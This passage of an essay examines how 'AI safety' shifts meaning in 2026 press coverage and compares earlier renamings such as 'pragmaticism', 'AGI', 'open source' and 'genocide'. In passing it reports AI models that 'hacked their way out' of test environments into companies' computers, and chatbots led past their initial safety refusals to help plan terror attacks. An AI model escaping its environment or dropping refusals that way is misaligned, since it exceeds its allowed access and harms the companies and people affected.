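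Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, called Coxon an "AI safety researcher", although he had worked on making AI more capable. His work was on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Leong seems to have chosen the label because Coxon resigned over the risk of extinction.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, used "AI safety" four times, with more than one meaning. A passage about catastrophe describes Anthropic as the lab "most concerned with AI safety". "AI safety practices" came under scrutiny because models had broken into other companies' computers. Executives who saw no conflict between "AI safety" and capability meant that stronger models usually follow users' intentions better. Readers could easily follow these shifts,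 but only because Nolan supplied the context each time.

Four items from one outlet show how far the meaning follows the story:

- On September 16, IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026) had "AI safety rules" among its keywords and a summary about keeping jobs secure.
- On September 27, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) used the phrase for outside checks on potentially dangerous models, without specifying the danger.
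- On October 8, IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) had "frontier AI safety" as a keyword for a story about losing control of AI, in which Coxon appeared again.
- On November 18, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) wrote of "safety refusals", meaning that chatbots had at first declined to help.

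Nine of the 14 items use "AI safety" or something very close to it. Five use it to mean extinction or loss of control, three use it to mean something milder or leave its meaning unclear, and Nolan's article switches between meanings.

Some of the clearest reports never use the phrase, including Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Huamani's Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which mentions only "safety". PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) uses another of the four terms in its title. Axios quotes Coxon's complaint that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He still thought the companies were understating the danger three years after their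 chief executives had signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

The sample is too small and lopsided to give a reliable percentage. All ten items about Coxon's resignation appeared on September 9 or 10, when a warning about extinction was the news, and most of the outlets are American. The sample also can't show a *return* to the narrow sense without a matching sample from an earlier year such as 2022. It shows at most that in the autumn of 2026 a journalist could write "AI safety" and mean extinction, if a nearby sentence made this clear. The Inquirer's article from the spring had been more careful, describing the worry about human extinction as "a cause sometimes dubbed AI safety".

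#### The broad sense survives

The broad sense is still in use, as Krueger acknowledges by citing the index of the International AI Safety Report. The report's first full edition, from January 2025, covered privacy, copyright and jobs as well as loss of control. In early December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI described its subject as "Risks from advanced AI and the work to reduce them". Below that, it listed a report that 42% of LinkedIn posts in July had been written entirely by AI, and another about Amazon's rules for AI toys.

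Political opponents initially dismissed "safety" as "woke", though Krueger isn't sure how well that worked. By 2026 some were attacking the narrow sense of the word instead. According to the Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of the president called the AI safety community "doomers". That insult makes sense only if "AI safety" means the people who expect a disaster, so these opponents may be helping to revive the narrow meaning.

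Some organizations switched to "security". Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, became the AI Security Institute. "Security" makes people think of spies, hackers and weapons, which may appeal to ministers and certainly excludes offensive chatbot replies. But it fits extinction less well because it suggests a human enemy, and Soares and Yudkowsky fear a machine that could cause extinction without one. The old name was also still in use in December 2026, when a story on the aggregator's page credited a warning to "the British AI Safety Institute".

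#### Events, arguments and names

Neither Coxon's warning nor its plain language was new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with earlier warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million people viewed his warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning drew more attention because of its timing. American opinion had turned against data centers around February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people in two polls opposed having one nearby. He adds that repeated exposure can spread a belief whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

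The wording may have contributed, since Leike wrote about a company's priorities and Coxon wrote about everyone dying. But Hinton spoke plainly when he left Google in 2023, as did the signatories of the statement later that month, and neither had this effect. The main difference by September 2026 was in the examples people could point to. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who backed Coxon, cited AI models that had recently "hacked their way out" of test environments and into real companies. Soares had quoted Senator Ted Cruz opposing regulation for fear of falling behind China, but Cruz now called the risk "scary as hell".

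None of this required a new name. In the earlier model, in which newcomers outnumber a term's first users, events like these raise *q*, the fraction of newcomers who mean extinction. People who first noticed "AI safety" in a story about Coxon learned the narrow sense, while people who first noticed it in November, in a story about chatbots and terrorism, learned a different one. If events and arguments can restore a term's meaning this way, later events can also undo the change.

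A plain warning also leaves people wanting to know what to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI, complained that Coxon's post left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The outcome, "kill all humans", was specific, but Axios called the warnings vague and impossible to appraise because they didn't explain how it would happen. Answering those questions takes organizations, laws and budgets, which all need names.

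Some of the people building those organizations now want to broaden "AI safety" again. Transformer quotes John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, as saying campaigners should "run full speed ahead" toward people worried about their children or about data centers. Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, fears that the movement would become an "omnicause" and drop extinction when it came time to write laws. Alex McCoy, a political organizer, replies that the movement will never match the industry's money without allies. According to Krueger, people who feared extinction made much the same bargain in 2015 to win engineers as allies. Campaigners now want voters, and a parent who joins because of a child's chatbot will probably learn "AI safety" as the name for that concern.

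## Earlier attempts to rename an idea in order to protect it

Long before the dispute over "AI safety", other people coined new words because the existing ones were too loose for what they meant. A philosopher did this in 1905, a lawyer in 1944, programmers in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI researchers in the 2000s. One of the new words kept its precise meaning but remained obscure, another became famous but vague, and the rest kept a fixed meaning only in certain places.

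### "Pragmaticism"

From the 1870s Charles Sanders Peirce held that a concept's whole meaning lies in the practical effects we would expect if it applied. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), calling something hard means that many other substances won't scratch it. He called this doctrine "pragmatism". Some of his friends preferred "practicalism", but Peirce had learned philosophy from Kant and considered the German words *praktisch* and *pragmatisch* "as far apart as the two poles".

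His friend William James made the word famous, starting with a lecture at Berkeley in 1898, but used it more loosely. James sometimes wrote as if the effects could include what a belief does for the believer, so that the comfort of a religious belief would help clarify what "God exists" means. Peirce wanted a rule for scientific reasoning and thought parts of James's version were bad logic. The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller took up the word next, followed by literary journals. Peirce complained that British critics were criticizing the word as a poor choice for meanings it was designed to exclude.

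In *What Pragmatism Is* (1905), Peirce gave up the word "pragmatism" and renamed his original doctrine "pragmaticism", "which is ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers". The joke followed from his theory that philosophy needed technical terms like those of chemistry and botany, each with a single meaning and no "sweetness or charms" to tempt loose writers. He thought whoever introduced a concept had a duty to name it, and everyone else had a duty to use that name and to resent any misuse as rude to the concept's inventor and harmful to philosophy. He also observed that probably no philosopher had ever given his doctrine a general name without the name soon taking on a broader meaning, and gave "utilitarianism" and "positivism" as examples.

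Peirce was willing to let others use "pragmatism" in a broader sense. He wrote that he felt only satisfaction at how usage had changed, and that the broader sense seemed to show "power of growth and vitality". *Kidnapping an ugly child* (Williams, 2018) quotes a letter from that year in which he proposed to keep "pragmatism" as a loose name for the whole group, himself included, and added that "the extra syllable will indicate the narrower meaning". People who use "AI existential safety" for one part of "AI safety" do much the same thing. Tact may also have influenced Peirce, since Williams points out that James was the real target and that Peirce still partly depended on James's fame and goodwill.

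The new word has kept its meaning for more than a century. Merriam-Webster's *pragmaticism* defines it as Peirce's doctrine, and Dictionary.com's entry *pragmaticism* adds that he used it to distinguish his view from James's. But each dictionary also quotes a newspaper using the word for ordinary practicality. The Washington Post wrote in 2022 that someone's "pragmaticism" sent a message to Saudi dissidents, and the Seattle Times in 2021 described a retired firefighter as "prone to pragmaticism". The writers presumably meant "pragmatism" and added a syllable by accident, so an ugly name may deter people from taking a word deliberately, but it can't prevent them from misusing it by mistake.

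Williams openly tried to claim Peirce's word "pragmaticism" for James. The article takes six criteria from what Peirce published in 1905, including accepting some version of his rule about practical effects, believing that metaphysics can be a proper inquiry, and holding that general laws are real. It then argues that James met all six. Because Peirce's word is so precise, the article can leave his definition unchanged and dispute only who satisfies it.

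Few people adopted "pragmaticism", though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers Peirce's view in its article "Pragmatism" and mentions the renaming in passing. Houser (2010), in *The Increasing Attractiveness of Classical Pragmatism*, argues that philosophers are increasingly drawn to the broad movement rather than to Peirce's narrow technical version. It is hard to say how much the word's ugliness protected it, because hardly anyone except students of Peirce has needed a name for exactly what he believed.

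### "Artificial general intelligence"

Artificial intelligence began as an attempt to build a thinking machine. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that has since been updated, says that most researchers turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem was so hard. They kept the name "AI". Underline's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a statement about the annual AGI conference, says it therefore became "necessary to use a new name" for research that still pursued the "Grand AI Dream". According to Wang, many of these researchers regard AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because narrower work had taken over the name.

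Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". One drawback of the existing term "strong AI" was that it implied everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed rude to people who had built, for example, an excellent chess machine. The philosopher John Searle had also used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds.

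Goertzel didn't love the new term and has criticized all three of its words, arguing, for example, that no real system will ever be completely general and that nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is. He learned a few years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warns that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could lead to an arms race and a world war. He wasn't trying to recover a lost research program.

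The name spread far beyond the people who had wanted it. About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, and now AI companies, newspapers and business contracts all use the term. But even the people at that workshop didn't agree on what AGI was, so the term started out with several meanings, as "alignment" did. At least four definitions are now in circulation:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
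- Many expert surveys ask about machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
- A psychometric definition, which the same report describes, adapts tests of human cognition in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. It gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with long-term memory among the most serious gaps.
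- Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need only have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A machine exactly as good as a typical worker at every job would meet the survey definition but not OpenAI's, which requires it to do better. One that outperformed people at most paid work but had a strange and patchy memory would meet OpenAI's definition but fail the psychometric test. A new system that could learn anything but hadn't yet learned much would count as an AGI only to Wang and Goertzel.

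People can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Hardly anyone disputed what the model had done, but people disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The 2026 paper compares "general intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts. These are complicated terms of approval that rival groups apply in their own ways, each knowing that the others don't accept its usage.

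The approval matters here because a company that is thought to have built an AGI gains prestige and probably investment, whereas nobody had a comparable incentive to claim the word "pragmaticism". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that make the models, so each definition is tied to the features of that company's best product. It also reports speculation, including from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI.

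Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights were to last only until AGI arrived. According to a personal blog, monkfrom.earth, the test for AGI changed from the wording in OpenAI's charter to a threshold of roughly $100 billion in profit, which became public in December 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, preserved on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they changed the contract so that its terms no longer depended on AGI, apparently before the panel had judged any declaration.

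Wang now complains that, under the influence of the media and large companies, many people treat "AGI" as another word for large language models and don't know that other approaches exist. The researchers who added the "G" after others took over the term "AI" have now seen the same thing happen to "AGI". They did get part of what they wanted, because building a generally intelligent machine is once again a respectable goal.

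### "Free software" and "open source"

Richard Stallman, a programmer, set out in 1983 to write an operating system that anyone could share and change. His Free Software Foundation published a definition of "free software" in 1986. The current version requires four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. But "free" also means "costing nothing", so most people would call a program free software even if the company giving it away kept its source code secret. The foundation has spent decades explaining that it means "free" as in free speech, not free beer.

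In February 1998, shortly after Netscape said it would release the source code of its web browser, Christine Peterson suggested replacing the name "free software" with "open source". Peterson worried that newcomers who heard "free" thought about the price. Other supporters also hoped that businesses would find the new name less preachy, so the change was only partly an attempt to protect a meaning. Richard Stallman still objects that "open source" leaves out the idea of freedom, which mattered most to him.

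Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative that same month to protect the new term, and published a ten-point definition. Among other things, a license has to let people modify and redistribute the software, and it can't discriminate against any group of users or field of work. The initiative failed to register "open source" as a trademark because the phrase was too descriptive, so it can't simply sue people who misuse it. Instead, it reviews licenses and publishes a list of those that qualify, which programmers and companies consult.

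The Open Source Initiative has influenced how companies use the term "open source". In 2021 the software company Elastic adopted a license that the initiative hadn't approved. The initiative said publicly that the license wasn't open source, and Elastic stopped using the term for its main products. In 2024 Elastic added an approved license and announced that its software was open source again. Courts have occasionally helped too. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld an order that stopped a company from advertising a database as "free and open source" when its license restricted commercial use.

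The definition has been harder to apply to AI because it was written for programs whose instructions people can read and edit. A language model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and called the model open source, although its license banned certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The initiative objected, and in October 2024 it published a separate definition of open source AI, which requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

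Meta rejected the new definition and said that no single definition of open source AI existed. Some veterans of the free software movement rejected it as too lax, because it doesn't require developers to release the training data, and without the data nobody can fully study or rebuild a model. The dispute has practical stakes because the EU's AI Act excuses some models from certain paperwork if their developers release them under a free and open-source license. Many people have meanwhile switched to "open-weight", which has caused much less argument because it means only that anyone can download the weights.

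### "Genocide"

In 1933, the Polish-Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin proposed new international crimes called "barbarity" and "vandalism", for attacks on human groups and on their culture, but governments didn't adopt them. He fled the German invasion in 1939 and lost most of his family in the Holocaust. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he introduced "genocide", from a Greek word for a race or tribe and a Latin ending for killing. He coined it because he thought existing words such as "denationalization" didn't convey the physical destruction of a people, not because an earlier word had been diluted.

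Lemkin coined "genocide" with a broad meaning that included attacks on a group's language, religion, institutions and livelihood as parts of a plan to destroy it. The United Nations convention of 1948 set a narrower definition, which has remained fixed since. It lists five acts: killing members of a group, seriously harming them, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children. These acts are genocide only when committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The drafters left out political groups and most of what Lemkin had said about culture.

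International courts have kept to the Genocide Convention's definition, even when this meant not calling terrible crimes genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that the 1995 Srebrenica massacre was genocide, but that the evidence didn't establish the necessary intent for the other atrocities of the Bosnian war. In 2015 it rejected genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had made against each other, again because neither had proved intent. The treaties and statutes that set up later criminal courts copied the convention's definition almost word for word.

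Outside courtrooms, people use the word "genocide" more widely, and many apply it to any enormous massacre, including those of political opponents. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission wrote in 2015 of "cultural genocide" in schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and languages. White nationalists call immigration "white genocide". Officials can also be reluctant to use such a strong word. During the killings in Rwanda in 1994, US government spokespeople would at first speak only of "acts of genocide", apparently because they feared that saying "genocide" would oblige their government to act.

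The legal and wider uses of "genocide" have coexisted for decades, and the wider use has not changed the law. When South Africa took Israel to the International Court of Justice in December 2023, both governments argued from the Genocide Convention's definition, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. California's statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" similarly binds developers and regulators but doesn't restrict how anyone else uses the term.

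### What the four cases have in common

| Word | Did the meaning hold? | Did the word spread? | Who enforces the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmaticism | Yes, apart from slips | Hardly | Nobody, though scholars of Peirce know the definition |
| Artificial general intelligence | No, and it was never fully agreed | Very widely | Nobody |
| Free software and open source | Mostly for software, but not for AI | Widely, "open source" more than "free software" | The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, with occasional help from courts |
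| Genocide | Yes in courts, no in public use | Very widely | International and national courts |

A word seems to have kept its meaning when few other people wanted to use it, or when an institution could correct misuse and impose consequences for it. "AGI" was popular and had no such institution, and people came to use it to mean different things.

Four chosen cases can suggest this pattern but can't prove it. They are famous, and people have presumably forgotten most failed attempts to rename something. The cases also differ in many ways besides enforcement, and only "pragmaticism" and "AGI" were straightforward attempts to recover a meaning that was lost when people used the original term more broadly. People who already agree on a definition will also find it easier to set up an organization to defend it, so the Open Source Initiative may be partly a result of agreement among programmers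 and not only a cause of it.

"Vegan" doesn't fit the pattern well. Donald Watson and a few others in England coined it in 1944, because "vegetarian" had come to include people who ate eggs and dairy products. They made it from the beginning and end of "vegetarian", after considering suggestions like "dairyban" and "benevore". The word is neither ugly nor obscure. Although it has spread around the world and companies have strong reasons to stretch it, a vegan meal still means one without meat, eggs or milk. The Vegan Society publishes a definition and licenses a trademark for products, but it can't control how restaurants or ordinary people use the word.

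The society's definition of "vegan" covers leather and animal testing as well as food, while many people now use the word only for a diet. But its core meaning has held remarkably well, probably because it is so easy to check. Ordinary users can do much of the enforcing themselves, since a vegan who finds milk in a dish will complain. That would be difficult with "AI existential safety", because nobody can easily check whether a research project makes extinction less likely.

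### Can anyone decide what a word means?

Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for deliberate attempts to improve the meanings of words. Peirce's rules for naming were an early example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the method to argue for a broad meaning of "AI safety". In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that people who attempt this have very little control over the result.

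Cappelen starts from externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends not only on what its speakers have in mind but also on how people used it in the past, what experts say, and what the world is like. In a well-known example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. He meant to follow local usage, and later speakers meant to follow his, but the name's meaning changed without anyone deciding to change it.

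On this view, changing a meaning would require changing a large and messy collection of facts, many of them in the past. Cappelen adds that we mostly don't know which facts matter or how they combine, so we couldn't work out which ones to change even if we had the power. He still thinks people will and should keep trying, much as they argue about how to end poverty even though they can't end it by arguing.

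Some replies accept the externalism but dispute the pessimism. Steffen Koch argues that control doesn't have to be immediate, because a group that keeps using a word differently can change its meaning over many years, even though no single speaker can change it today. Mark Pinder suggests the less ambitious target of what a speaker means by a word on a particular occasion. An author can control this by defining the word at the start of a paper, whatever it means elsewhere. Critch did this with "existential safety", and his readers understood him.

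Small expert communities have more control over what a word means than isolated authors do, because other people defer to them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Most people can't tell gold from a good imitation, so they rely on someone who can. In 2006 a few hundred astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and schoolbooks around the world soon changed, although some planetary scientists still reject the definition. This kind of deference works only if the experts mostly agree and the public knows who they are. Experts disagree about what "AGI" means, and many of the best known work for companies that would gain from a particular definition.

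Laws and standards bodies can define a word for their own purposes even if not everyone accepts the definition. A court can decide what "genocide" means in a trial, and a foundation can decide what "AI existential safety" means on an application form. Cappelen's pessimism is most convincing about how people use the word elsewhere. A judge can refuse to convict someone of genocide but can't stop a newspaper from using the word, and most of the newspaper's readers will never see the judge's definition.
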